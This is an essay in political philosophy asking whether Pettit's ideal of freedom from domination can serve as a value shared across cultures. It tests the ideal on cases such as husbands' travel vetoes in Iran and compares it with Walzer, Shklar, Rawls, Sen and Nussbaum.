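# Freedom from Domination as a Common Value Across Cultures

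## Thin and thick values, and three meanings of freedom

Freedom from domination means that no other person or body has unchecked power to interfere in one's choices. The idea goes back to the Roman Republic, and over the past three decades a group of philosophers known as republicans (unrelated to the American party), most prominently Philip Pettit, have revived it as an account of political liberty. People who disagree about family, religion and the good life might still agree on the value of this freedom, and it could then guide law and criticism across borders without making everyone live alike. Whether it can do so depends first on what it requires, which the example of one marriage can show.

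A woman lives in a country where the law allows a husband to forbid his wife to travel abroad. Her husband has never done so. She visits her sister overseas every spring, and he drives her to the airport. Is she free to travel?

Iran has laws like this. A married woman there needs her husband's permission to get a passport or go abroad, according to the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025), and he can withdraw it at any time and request a travel ban. Human Rights Watch's *Trapped* (2023), a survey of 20 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, describes similar powers in Gaza, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, where a male guardian can go to a court or notify the authorities.

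In one sense the woman is free. Interference is an act by which one agent deliberately removes, penalises or misrepresents another's options, and her husband has done none of these. (The state does burden her trip slightly by requiring his signature, so suppose that he signed years ago.) Isaiah Berlin, who gave the best-known modern account of freedom from interference, compared options to doors and wanted every door open, including those a person has no wish to use. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, repeats Berlin's argument that if only blocked wishes counted against freedom, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. A wife who stops wanting to travel because she expects a refusal is in the same position as the prisoner. She has adjusted her wishes to fit her options, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

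Pettit objects to Berlin that open doors give a person little freedom if a doorkeeper can shut them at will. The woman's doors are open, but her husband is the doorkeeper. She travels because he lets her, so she lacks freedom from domination, however kind he is. The Romans had in mind a slave who remains unfree no matter how much an easy-going master allows. Pettit (2026) still starts from that example in *Domination and Subordination*.

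The same point applies outside the Middle East. In Ethics Matters' *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status*, Pettit uses the example of Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her, but Norwegian law lets him decide whether she leaves the house, whom she sees and which church she attends. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Mounk recalls that John Stuart Mill wanted to renounce the rights that English law gave him over his wife, but could not. Mill's difficulty shows that removing a husband's power requires a change in the rules, even if he has a good character.

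Some philosophers doubt that non-domination is a separate kind of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes their view that it is just an obscure name for *secure* non-interference. If the husband is so steady that the chance of a ban is close to nil, they argue, it is unclear what his wife lacks. Republicans reply with the example of a slave who studies his master's moods and learns to stay on his good side. The master interferes with him less and less, yet it sounds wrong to say that the slave is becoming freer. A wife who saves her requests for evenings when her husband is in a good mood is doing something similar.

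Real cases do not quite settle the dispute. In May 2017 the husband of Zahra Nemati, an Iranian archer with two Paralympic gold medals, barred her from leaving the country after she filed for divorce. Women also told Human Rights Watch that husbands use this power in divorce to make wives give up money or other rights. A republican will say that the husbands had this power all along. A critic can reply that such cases only show that the risk of interference was higher than it looked. The two sides would recommend the same reform for most actual marriages, since nobody can be sure of a husband's goodwill after the marriage has broken down. They disagree only about cases where the goodwill is certain, which are rare.

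Autonomy, by contrast, means governing one's life by values one has examined and endorsed. (Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for acting willingly.) If nobody forces a gambler to gamble but he cannot act on his own wish to stop, he is free from interference but lacks self-mastery, which is closely related to autonomy. Whether the woman in the example is autonomous depends on details the example leaves out. She may know women who live otherwise and still hold to her faith and its view of marriage after thinking hard about them. Or her family may have brought her up never to raise the question. Her husband has the same legal power either way, and Pettit counts a hindrance as reducing freedom even when the person welcomes it. Conversely, a woman whom no law or person holds back may live by habits she has never examined. A person can be free of domination without mastering herself or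 becoming any particular sort of person.

This distinction matters to anyone judging between cultures. A reformer who wants the woman to be autonomous has to ask how she came by her religion, and Berlin feared that this sort of inquiry leads people to coerce others in the name of what those others "truly" want. A reformer who wants her free from domination has to ask about the law. Iranian marriage contracts illustrate the difference. The Home Office notes that a couple can write in the wife's right to travel, which appears to remove the husband's veto while leaving the marriage and her religion as they were.

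### Thin and thick values

The three freedoms differ in how much cultural content they include, and the usual terms for this difference, "thin" and "thick", come from the American political theorist Michael Walzer. A thin value is stated with so little content that people with very different ways of life could each accept it. Thick values are the detailed ideals of a particular culture, such as filial piety, modesty, honour or self-reliance. Walzer (1994) begins *Thick and Thin* with a television clip from late 1989 of people marching through Prague with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little of their culture and had not lived under their government, but he understood the signs at once and could have carried one.

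This was possible because the marchers meant only a few basic things. They wanted leaders who did not lie to them, an end to arbitrary arrests, impartial law enforcement and no more privileges for the party elite, not a theory of truth or a principle of distribution. Walzer expected that when the same people later designed a health service or a school system, they would argue from their own history and feel no need for the rest of the world to agree. He still treats the thin minimum as important, calling it "morality close to the bone" and observing that people insist on it most passionately when someone denies it to them.

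In *Thick and Thin*, Walzer argues that people grow up inside a complete morality with its stories, rituals and ranks. The thin values come into view only on special occasions, typically a crisis or a confrontation with tyranny, when outsiders recognise something in a foreign protest that their own morality also contains. This minimum consists of "reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities". Walzer had once written of a core morality that different cultures elaborate differently, but he now finds that image misleading because it suggests that every morality has the same starting point. Nobody can live by the minimum alone or state it in a neutral language. Walzer puts his own list (rules against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny) in the language of rights, which he says is simply how Americans and Europeans of his time talk about wrongs that no one should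 have to endure.

If Walzer is right, anyone arguing that freedom from domination is a common value would have to look for it in each tradition, in the terms that tradition uses, rather than derive it from premises about human reason and conclude that every culture is committed to it. Philosophers have begun to do this for the moral minimum generally. Ames, Lim and Yang (2025), in *Formulating a Minimalist Morality for a New Planetary Order*, bring together writers on Confucian, Buddhist, Indian, Islamic, Ubuntu and other traditions, with Walzer among the contributors, to get beyond purely liberal versions of the minimum.

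If we look for the value in each culture instead of deriving it, we may find that some culture lacks it. Erin Kelly raises a related objection to Walzer, who holds that principles of justice are properly grounded only where a society's shared meanings support them. In *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, she argues that such a theory cannot guarantee minimum standards of justice inside every society. Where local meanings endorse the husband's veto, the wife seems to have nothing to appeal to. Walzer does say that a regime that violates the minimum is deficient, but that answers Kelly only for wrongs the minimum already covers.

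(Philosophers also speak of "thick concepts" such as "cruel", which describe and evaluate at once, and that distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams, is a different one.)

### Who speaks for a culture

Kelly's worry is strongest if a society has a single set of meanings, but societies seldom do. Relativism, the view that moral judgements are true, justified or binding only relative to a culture or framework, faces the same difficulty, because someone has to say which judgement is the culture's.

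Until August 2019, a Saudi woman of any age needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad. The government dropped the rule for women aged 21 and over after long campaigning by women's rights activists and an outcry over the forcible return of women who had fled. When judges in Gaza ruled in February 2021 that guardians could seek travel bans on unmarried women, women protested outside the council building with signs in Arabic. Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia have removed references to wives' obedience from their family laws, but 15 other countries in the region keep rules that require a wife to obey her husband or live with him, or that penalise her for leaving home without his permission. Such pressures are not confined to one religion. Two Lebanese Christian women told Human Rights Watch that their bishops had advised them to stay with abusive husbands because a church court might otherwise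 take their children away.

Reformers disagree with one another too. A female member of Iran's parliament proposed easing the passport law for academics, athletes, pilgrims and some others, but the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Married Women in Iran Still Need “Permission” to Travel Abroad* points out that all of them would still have needed a signature from either a husband or a prosecutor. Customs that look permanent can also end. Spanish law required wives to obey their husbands, and to seek their permission for many ordinary acts, until a reform in May 1975.

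This evidence has limits. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation and reports mainly on people whom the rules have hurt. Its survey also records the defence that guardianship protects women, and some women may well believe it. Protests show that a culture contains dissent, but not that the dissenters are a majority, or that they object to unchecked power as such rather than to the way men have used it. The record does rule out the simple argument that outsiders must accept a practice because it belongs to a culture, which is often made by the people who hold the power in question.

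### Four tests for a common value

A value must do four things to serve people across such disagreements, and freedom from domination is tested against them below.

1. It must be definite enough to rule something out.
2. People must be able to accept it from within many outlooks, each for reasons of their own.
3. It must leave room for different ways of life.
4. It must not depend on one culture's ideal of the person.

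The tests are hard to satisfy together. "Justice" on a placard wins agreement nearly everywhere because it leaves so much open. If the placard also said that no husband may veto his wife's journeys, some supporters would withdraw their support. A value that everyone accepts may therefore be of no use to the woman in the example, and one that helps her will have opponents. So acceptance from within must mean roughly that a person could come to hold the value by drawing on their own tradition, without first converting to someone else's. It cannot require that every member of every culture already agrees.

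Values also differ in how much room they leave for different ways of life. If her husband loses his veto, the woman can still keep her faith, dress modestly, put her family before a career and ask his advice about every trip. A defender of the old law may fairly answer that a husband's authority was itself part of the way of life. But any value definite enough to rule something out will restrict some way of life, so it is more useful to ask how much it restricts.

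The fourth test differs from acceptance because a value can spread widely and still reflect the particular place it came from, as Walzer thinks the language of rights does. Autonomy may fail this test, since it is an ideal of a person who stands back from inherited beliefs and examines them. Freedom from domination does not require such a person, which is a good part of its appeal. However, Shand (2014), reviewing Pettit's *Just Freedom*, admires the idea but thinks Pettit is too optimistic that everyone gives it enough weight to direct their other values, since many people would rather keep their control over others. Walzer also criticises Jürgen Habermas's proposal that the moral minimum should consist of fair rules for debate. He says that rules meant to make speakers free and equal, and to liberate them from domination, are already "rather more than minimal".

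Walzer's list of minimal wrongs includes tyranny and oppression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination gives the tyrant's power over his subjects as a standard example, along with the master's over the slave and men's over women in patriarchal societies. So part of the candidate value falls well within Walzer's minimum. The kindly husband is a harder case because, while marchers anywhere can recognise the wrong a secret policeman does, it is much less obvious that people outside the republican tradition see any wrong in a power that nobody has used.

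## Defining domination so that the test works in any culture

Whether the kindly husband dominates his wife depends on what domination is. *Freedom as Antipower* (Pettit, 1996) sets three conditions. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, can do so with impunity and at will, and would thereby affect choices the other is in a position to make.

The husband meets all three conditions. He has the capacity to interfere because the passport office acts on his word. No court will punish him for using it, and he need not give a reason. The trip is also a choice his wife could make, since she has the fare and a sister to visit.

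Two of the conditions are stricter than they look. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit says that people who do not know they have the means to interfere do not yet have the power to interfere. A husband who had never heard of the travel law would not dominate his wife through it until he learned of it. Once he knew, he would dominate her even if she had never heard of it herself. The condition about available choices sets aside natural limits. For Pettit, the question of whether someone else controls a person's choice arises only if the person could otherwise make that choice, so it would not arise if illness kept the woman from flying. He still cares about such limits, partly because a sick or poor person is easier to dominate.

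### What counts as a check

Republicans disagree mostly about "at will". They traditionally call power of this kind "arbitrary", which in ordinary English suggests a bad or groundless decision. Pettit uses the word only to describe power that is unchecked, whether its holder uses it well or badly. This definition helps across cultures because two people can agree that nothing stops a husband while disagreeing about how a good husband behaves. But it doesn't specify what sort of check is enough, and republicans have given three answers.

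Pettit first held that interference is not arbitrary if it in some way tracks the interests of those subject to it, as McBride explains in *Freedom as non-domination* (2015). Something must force the powerful person to track those interests, so doing it by luck is not enough. Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), instead holds that power is not arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals constrain it and everyone concerned knows about them. Pettit's later answer is that the people under a power must themselves control it. In a stock example, a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells him to hand it back only on a day's notice. If the friend refuses to return the key tonight, he interferes but does not dominate the drinker, because he is acting on the drinker's terms.

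These answers can lead to different conclusions about the same case, as an invented example shows. The elder of a farming family decides whether its younger members may leave to work in the city. Custom allows him to refuse only if the harvest needs every hand or an old parent would have nobody to look after them. The village's other elders know the custom as well as he does and will overrule him if he refuses for any other reason. His niece wants to go. She had no say in the custom, has no seat among the elders and cannot bring a complaint herself. Her uncle is fond of her and has always let people leave, even at harvest.

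On Lovett's account she is mostly free of domination, because known and effective rules constrain her uncle. He still dominates her to the extent that he has discretion at harvest, when he may refuse or not as he likes. Oddly, if custom *obliged* him to refuse at harvest, he would not dominate her at all, because he would have no discretion, even though she would have fewer chances to leave.

On the interest account, his fondness is irrelevant because nothing forces him to be fond. The test is whether the custom makes him serve her interests, and that is hard to say. Both rules benefit her in some way, since she eats from the harvest and may grow old in the village, but she also has an interest in the job. Pettit's early work refers to people's "avowed interests", a phrase that *Freedom and Actual Interference* takes up in criticising him. Using avowed interests would at least stop the elders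 from deciding her interests for her, but it does not settle the case, because she may sincerely avow both an interest in the job and an interest in what the rules provide.

On the control account she is dominated, though no longer mainly by her uncle. The other elders check him, but nobody in her position checks them. Giving younger people a voice in the custom and a right of appeal would remedy this, and the two grounds for refusal could stay as they are. She might still be refused one autumn. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for state decisions that would also apply to this one. Under that test, she should have good reason to think that the decision simply went against her, and that the procedure would have produced it without anyone's ill will.

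Each of these accounts has a drawback for comparing cultures. Lovett's is the easiest to apply to another culture, because an outsider only has to find out what the rules are and whether they bind. But if the custom also obliged the elder to refuse every woman, he would have no discretion, and Lovett could not call the result domination. The interest account would count the rule as domination, but only once people agree on what a woman's interests are, and cultures often disagree about that. The control account avoids both problems by requiring that people have a voice, though many hierarchies don't allow women and the young even that much. It still seems the best of the three for a test that must rule something out, provided that councils, appeals and revisable customs can count as control along with elections.

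### Basic liberties and local conditions

No society could protect every choice against everybody. A host who decides where guests sit has unchecked power over one of their choices, but that does not make them unfree. Pettit therefore distinguishes the domination of a choice, which may always be bad to some degree, from the domination of a person, which requires power over that person's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, speaking, associating with others, moving house, obtaining material resources and making contracts.

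In *Republicanism Across Cultures*, Pettit requires that a basic liberty be a choice that everyone can exercise and enjoy together. Choosing one's own friends meets this requirement because everyone in a town can do it without spoiling the same choice for the rest. A husband's authority over his wife's journeys does not, whatever its place in his tradition, because spouses cannot both have the last word. Pettit also requires that each basic liberty leave room for the others. This rules out giving each spouse a veto over the other's journeys, which would treat them alike but leave neither with a secure choice to travel.

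These conditions are better at ruling choices out than at deciding which ones belong on the list. Visiting a sister abroad passes, but so does collecting stamps. Selecting among the choices that pass depends on their importance for a flourishing life, and a traditionalist may deny that foreign travel matters much to a wife's flourishing. Pettit leaves the details to constitutions, statutes and courts, and expects the list to vary with technology and culture. He cites the historian Valentina Arena, who found that the Roman list contained what Romans thought necessary for a free life in Rome.

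Pettit has this kind of variation in mind when he calls non-domination a *structural* ideal, meaning that it has the same definition in every society but requires different things under different local conditions. A *substantive* ideal requires the same things everywhere, for instance that each family own its land. Adam Smith's example of the linen shirt shows how a structural ideal works. Smith noted that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a day labourer in the Europe of his time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The ideal of being able to appear in public without shame is the same in both societies, but meeting it requires different clothes.

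Property works in much the same way. Among herders who share a pasture, a family needs a grazing right that the chief cannot withdraw after a quarrel. A tenant in a city needs a lease and a period of notice. A wage earner may need unemployment pay, or a second employer within reach, so that the first cannot dictate how she votes. These protections have little in common, but each stops someone from cutting off another person's livelihood at will. Copying the property law of a freer country can therefore make things worse. If a government divided the pasture into private plots, whoever received the plot with the well could dominate all the others.

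Protection against domination need not always come from a court. Pettit thinks that law is essential for defining the basic liberties but not for defending each of them. Social norms, or the fear of losing people's esteem, may be enough to keep a rich person from using certain powers. If everyone in a village would shun a man who closed the well, the village may not need a law about wells. But an outsider should ask whether the neighbours would also shun him for keeping an unpopular widow from the water.

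### The eyeball test

Security comes in degrees, and Pettit uses the eyeball test to determine when people have enough of it. In the wording that Bookforum quotes, they have enough when they can "look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference". Pettit sets aside excessive timidity, so a nervous person does not count as unfree just for being nervous. He also says that people must be able to pass the test by "the most demanding local standards".

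The reference to local standards might allow the travel law in a society that expects wives to be a little afraid of their husbands. "Most demanding" seems meant to prevent this, since few societies have only one view of what a person should have to put up with, and the test uses the strictest. That works less well where even the strictest view is lax. In his 2026 statement of the test, Pettit does not mention local standards and refers simply to any good reason for fear or deference that is based on another's power of interference. This version is safer because whether a person has a reason to be afraid is a matter of fact, even though local standards can reasonably affect how much protection she needs.

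Pettit says the test concerns people's reasons for meeting or avoiding another's eyes, not the behaviour itself. Taken literally, it would fail in the many places, including some with Confucian ideas of respect, where young people lower their eyes before an elder. Pettit notes that an undominated person may defer out of shyness or to win someone's affection, while a dominated one may stare back out of courage. So to apply the test to a girl who lowers her eyes, one has to find out what would happen if she looked up. If her grandmother would feel hurt and the neighbours would think her badly brought up, she still passes. But if her uncle would take her out of school, she fails, even when she does look straight at him.

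Some cases are harder. Pettit also lists the hope of someone's patronage among the innocent reasons for deference, which may surprise people who have depended on a patron. A penalty replaces an option with a worse one, but he says that an offer one can refuse only adds an option, so a patron who withholds a favour has not interfered. Applying this distinction requires knowing what people could already count on, which differs between cultures. If custom promises every son a share of the land, a father who threatens to leave his son out is threatening a penalty, but if parents may leave their money to anyone, he is only declining to make a gift. The definition is the same in both cases, but an outsider who doesn't know the local inheritance rules cannot tell whether the son has reason to be afraid.

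### A kind master and a quarrelsome neighbour

A numerical example sharpens the doubt about *secure* non-interference, which is that the wife lacks nothing if her husband is unlikely enough to impose a ban. Suppose two women each sell vegetables on 50 market days a year. One has a master who may keep her at home whenever he likes, and there is a 1% chance that he will do so on a given day. The other has a quarrelsome neighbour, and there is a 5% chance that he will block her path on a given day. The law forbids him to do this, and each time he does, she can take him to court, where he will have to pay heavily.

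The first woman can expect to lose one market day every two years, and the second five. If freedom depends on how probable interference is, the woman with the master is freer. Pettit ranks the second woman as freer because the first needs her master's permission every morning. The neighbour breaks the law more often than the master says no, but he cannot interfere with impunity, and the second woman does not need his permission.

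The best-known defenders of a probability-based view, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, do not simply accept that the master's servant is freer. Carter, in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, wants to define freedom in purely empirical terms, and on his and Kramer's approach a person's overall freedom depends on which *combinations* of actions others would leave open. *Freedom and Actual Interference* summarises how this applies to a slave with a lenient master: he is unfree because interference would follow if he stopped being subservient. The 1% in the example probably holds only while the woman flatters her master. Suppose it would rise to 40% if she spoke her mind to him. (Giving the two combinations equal weight is a simplification.)

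| | Goes to market and stays deferential | Goes to market and speaks her mind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with the master | 99% | 60% | 79.5% |
| Woman with the neighbour | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The probability-based ranking now matches Pettit's. The rankings would differ again only if the chance of the master interfering stayed at 1% whatever she said or did. Carter and Kramer would then have to call her the freer of the two, and Pettit would not.

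Such a master is hard to imagine, but the case shows what each side cares about. Pettit concedes that people reasonably worry more as interference becomes more likely, but he holds that being in someone's power is a separate reason for concern, however unlikely interference is. The servant of this unusual master gets to market more often than the other woman, so she might sensibly refuse to change places with her. A republican can grant that and still deny that the servant is freer. Critics will suspect that calling her unfree now only restates that she has a master, and it is not obvious how to convince them otherwise.

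For judging foreign practices, though, Pettit's test has a practical advantage. An outsider can read a marriage law, or ask villagers what the elder may refuse, much more easily than she can estimate the chance that a particular husband will become cruel in the next ten years. She must still check whether the law works. The neighbour could block the second woman's path more or less at will, and so would dominate her too, if the courts never heard her complaints or if he were so rich that damages would not deter him.

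Other critics argue that the focus on power leads to absurd results. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses an example from Gerald Gaus, in which a former Soviet general in 1990s Ukraine keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. He never thinks of firing them, and nobody knows about him. Gaus finds it counterintuitive that his own freedom should increase when the general gives the missiles away. Lovett avoids this result by limiting domination to existing social relationships, in which people already take account of one another. The paper rejects this restriction because someone can dominate people by manipulating them without their noticing. It accepts that the general makes others less free, and treats the example as a sign that institutions have failed to monitor a dangerous power. The dispute matters little for comparing cultures,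 since wives, tenants and nieces know who has power over them.

Thomas Simpson and the philosopher Niko Kolodny raise a related objection that would do more damage. They argue that any group of people *could* join forces against any individual. If that possibility counts as domination, everyone is dominated in every society, and we cannot use the value to distinguish a good village from a bad one. Pettit replies that domination requires an agent who can interfere now. The mere chance that such an agent will come to exist is not domination, though it deserves concern in proportion to its likelihood. His example of a group that already dominates someone is a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him if he taunted a newcomer or told him to leave. They dominate the newcomer even before anyone speaks. Neighbours can likewise dominate a woman who goes out alone,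 even without a leader or a written rule, provided each knows that the rest would join in punishing her.

### Subordination as a rival complaint

Kolodny also has a rival account of what is wrong with slavery and patriarchal marriage. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people mainly have a claim against *subordination*, being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. A woman may be subordinate because someone has power over her, as republicans say. But as Pettit sets out the view, she may also be subordinate because others have more power than she does over third parties, or because people give others more regard than they give her for no good reason. Kolodny thinks such an inequality is less bad, or not bad at all, if something tempers it, for example if it is brief, confined to one setting or easy to escape.

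Kolodny thinks that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" express this complaint about inferiority. Pettit thinks this is wrong, because a master is first of all someone with power over others, and his slaves' main complaint is surely that they are at his mercy. For Kolodny, power subordinates someone only if the stronger party uses it or welcomes having it, or the weaker party responds with fear, gratitude or placating behaviour. Pettit argues that, on this view, Nora's problem would be solved without any change in the law if her husband were entirely well disposed and regretted the power the law gave him. It also follows that a wife could end her subordination by becoming defiant, and would be partly to blame if she did not. For a republican, a legal check on the husband is what makes the wife free, whatever either of them feels. Pettit compares this check to antibodies, which make a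 person immune to a disease just by being in the blood.

This reply is strong in the case of marriage. It does not show that subordination is unimportant, and Pettit does not claim it does. He allows that both ideals may draw on the same examples, and quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined".

Non-domination has an advantage as a value for many cultures because applying it doesn't require judging most forms of rank. Someone applying Kolodny's ideal to a society with honorific speech and seats of honour for the old would have to decide whether age merits the extra regard, and cultures disagree about that. With Pettit's ideal, they would only have to ask what the old can do to the young. But non-domination overlooks some real injuries. Members of a low caste might have secure rights, secure jobs and equal protection from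 the police, while none of their neighbours would eat with them. Under Pettit's definition, this shunning would not count as domination unless it gave someone power over their basic liberties.

### Does the value presuppose autonomy or equality?

Pettit denies that non-domination rests on a culturally specific picture of the person. In a passage that McBride quotes from the 1997 book *Republicanism*, he calls personal self-mastery, or autonomy, "a richer ideal" than non-domination. He would have the state protect everyone from domination and leave autonomy to those who want it. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, says Pettit uses non-domination to defend a state that is neutral between conceptions of the good.

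McBride finds the ideal distinctive and attractive but is not convinced that it is quite so independent. Pettit's background theory of human agency holds that to be an agent at all is to have a kind of "discursive control", roughly the ability to reason with others and answer for what one thinks and does. On that theory, everyone has some basic interest in autonomy, whatever their ideals. McBride concludes that Pettit's republicanism rests on more philosophical assumptions than the political liberalism of John Rawls, who tried to justify political principles without relying on any one view of the good life.

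The objection seems right about Pettit's philosophy as a whole but less damaging to the definition. Applying the three conditions requires only people who want things and other people who could stop them. Pettit's theory of agency gives one reason to object to such power. Others might object because they believe that a ruler who answers to nobody offends God, or that husbands with unchecked power make homes unhappy.

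Equality is harder to separate from the value. Republicans want each person to have adequate security *equally* with others, and Pettit quotes Cicero's remark about liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". This equality covers only protection from other people's power, so it is compatible with differences in income, honour and religious office. Even this limited equality was once a radical demand. In the history that McBride takes from Pettit, Jeremy Bentham and his followers preferred to define freedom as non-interference partly because servants could have that kind of freedom while remaining servants. Freedom from domination for everyone would have threatened the relation of master and servant.

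The definition also assumes that individuals are what matter morally. McBride finds an "underlying moral individualism" in Pettit's work, and Pettit accepts that domination matters only for what it does to individual people, even when its target is a group. Suppose an elder says that a marriage is a matter between two families, so the bride's refusal was never her choice to lose. A republican cannot refute him with the idea of unchecked power alone, and has to reply that whether to enter the marriage belongs among her basic liberties because she is the one who will live in it. This premise is weaker than an ideal of autonomy, because it allows her to decide by obedience, by faith or by asking her mother. But it is still about individuals, and a family that sees itself as the only party to the marriage would have to give up part of that view to accept it.

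## Comparing freedom from domination with other minimal values

If the common value were more modest, a family that sees itself as the only party to a marriage would have less to give up. Philosophers have proposed several alternatives. Judith Shklar wanted politics to start from avoiding cruelty and fear. Walzer listed a few things that nearly every society forbids, and John Rawls drew up a short list of human rights that he thought some non-liberal societies could accept. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made the more ambitious proposal that everyone should have certain basic capabilities.

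Four cases help distinguish these values. The first is slavery. The second is a despot whom nobody can remove or overrule, but who governs gently and leaves people their property and religion. The third is a society where the government consults every group and answers its objections, but people do not have equal votes. The fourth is a wife whose kind husband could forbid her to travel.

### What each value requires

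Shklar built her position around avoiding an evil rather than pursuing a good. She described that evil as "cruelty and the fear it inspires, and the very fear of fear itself" (quoted in Kaufmann, *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*). In a passage in Dissent, she defines cruelty narrowly, as deliberately causing a weaker person physical pain in order to make them distressed and afraid. Her essay "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) deals only with politics and ways of restraining people who might abuse power. Invernizzi (2026), in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, therefore takes her main concern to be public cruelty, which arises when institutions make some people much stronger than others. Shklar's value leaves people free to live by almost any creed or custom that does not terrorise anyone.

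Walzer's list of minimal prohibitions in *Thick and Thin* includes tyranny and oppression, but his earlier list, in the 1980s lectures *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, names only murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty. He thinks that virtually every society has come to forbid these four after long trial and error, and he writes "almost universal" only to protect himself against "the odd anthropological example". But each society works out for itself what counts as murder or betrayal, so a society could accept all four prohibitions and still exempt slaveholders. Virginia did something like this in 1669, when it enacted that a master committed no felony if a slave who resisted him died under punishment.

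Rawls asked in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) which non-liberal societies a liberal one should accept as equals. His answer depends on a class of urgent human rights:

- life, including the means of subsistence
- freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation
- some liberty of conscience, though not necessarily an equal liberty
- personal property
- the treatment of similar cases alike

Rawls leaves unrestricted free speech, a general ban on discrimination, and free elections in which everyone can vote out of his list of urgent rights. A "decent" society respects the urgent rights and does not attack its neighbours. Its judges and officials must also sincerely believe that the law serves a common good, and be willing to defend it in public.

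Rawls illustrates this with an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims may hold its highest offices, but people of other faiths can practise their religion without fear and can command troops. Everyone belongs to a group, and a body that includes some of the group's members speaks for it. When a group objects, the rulers must give reasons. If the objectors find the reasons poor, they may protest again, and the rulers must then reply more fully.

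For Sen and Nussbaum, a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as being well nourished, moving about or taking part in the life of a community. Sen would let each society decide through public discussion which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment, and wants every constitution to guarantee a threshold level of each. Nobody has to use a capability, so a monk who chooses to fast still has the capability to be well nourished, while a starving man does not.

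### Four cases

The table gives the verdict that each value seems to support. Several of these verdicts are disputable.

| | Slavery | Kind despot | Consultation without equal votes | Wife who needs a kind husband's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding cruelty and fear (Shklar) | Wrong | Wrong, because he may turn cruel | Doubtful | Acceptable unless she is afraid |
| Walzer's four prohibitions | Cruelty wrong, ownership not mentioned | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
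| Decency (Rawls) | Wrong | Wrong, but no violation of urgent rights | Acceptable | Unclear |
| Basic capabilities (Nussbaum's list) | Wrong | Wrong | Probably wrong | Wrong |
| Freedom from domination | Wrong | Wrong | Depends on whether the groups can stop the rulers | Wrong |

The values in the table all give reasons to object to slavery, but the reasons differ. Walzer's four prohibitions cover cruelty such as whipping but not ownership itself, so they give little protection to a slave whose master is easy-going. His later list protects such a slave better because it also prohibits oppression. Rawls objects to the ownership itself, because a slave economy runs on commands that masters impose by force and so is not a system of cooperation.

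Shklar and the republicans would both put checks on the kind despot. Shklar would do so because he might become cruel, as rulers whom nobody can restrain often do. If his subjects somehow knew that he would never become cruel, she would object much less, but republicans would object just as strongly. Rawls calls such governments "benevolent absolutisms". They honour most human rights, but he does not count them as well-ordered because their people have no meaningful part in political decisions.

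Kazanistan is the hardest case for freedom from domination. On Lovett's account of arbitrary power, its rulers may dominate hardly anyone, because known procedures bind them. Pettit's later account requires the people to control their government, but Kazanistan's rulers weigh what the groups tell them and then decide for themselves. Rawls describes no way for a group to block a decision. He remarks in a note that rulers in Islamic history often consulted people to secure their loyalty or to learn how strong the opposition was. Shklar would probably distrust the arrangement too. She thought people needed a fair amount of equal power to defend their rights, so she described liberalism as married to democracy, though only for convenience.

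The values differ most in the case of the wife. Her husband inflicts no pain, and if he is gentle enough she may not be afraid of him, so Shklar's value, at least on a narrow reading, gives her little to appeal to. Hall argues in *Complacent and Conservative?* that such readings get Shklar wrong and that her work contains a more demanding concern for the weak and powerless. On his reading, the wife might object to the law that leaves her dependent, even though nobody has hurt her.

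Rawls is hard to place here. His list of urgent rights does not mention marriage or travel, but he says that a decent society must allow people to emigrate and help them do so, and a wife who needs a signature to leave does not have that right. In a note, he adds that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights may all count as human rights proper, "pending certain questions of interpretation". Article 13 gives everyone the right to leave any country, and Article 16 gives spouses equal rights during marriage. If we take the note at face value, the travel law violates human rights and Rawls's list is much longer than it looks. But the same range of articles includes protection against discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with a country that reserves its high offices for Muslims, so Rawls probably claimed more in the note than he needed to.

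Nussbaum's list includes being able to move freely from place to place, and a constitution that guaranteed this could hardly leave it up to husbands. The answer is less clear for Sen, because the wife does visit her sister every spring. Pettit once argued that Sen's approach, properly understood, already requires that a capability not depend on anyone's favour. Sen resisted this in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with the example of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house alone. In the first case nobody helps her, in the second willing volunteers always take her wherever she wants to go, and in the third she has servants who must obey her. Sen says a republican sees freedom only in the third case, whereas the capability approach also captures the enormous difference between the first two.

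This seems right, and it counts against treating freedom from domination as the only value that matters. A republican can reply that the woman should have a legal right to help, so that she doesn't have to stay on good terms with the volunteers to get it. But in a country too poor to fund that right, the volunteers still improve her life a great deal, and a test based only on power would not count that improvement.

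### The cost of ruling more out

The more practices a value rules out, the more people have a reason to reject it. Walzer's four prohibitions do not require a gentle despot or a gentle husband to give up any power, which helps explain why nearly everyone can accept them and why they do not help the husband's wife. Rawls asks more, since a despot would have to start consulting people. Freedom from domination would require husbands, landlords and rulers to give up powers they may never have abused, which makes it one of the more demanding values in the table. It is less demanding on some subjects, however. Nussbaum's list gives a farmer whose crops fail in a drought a claim to food, while freedom from domination does not, because nobody has dominated him.

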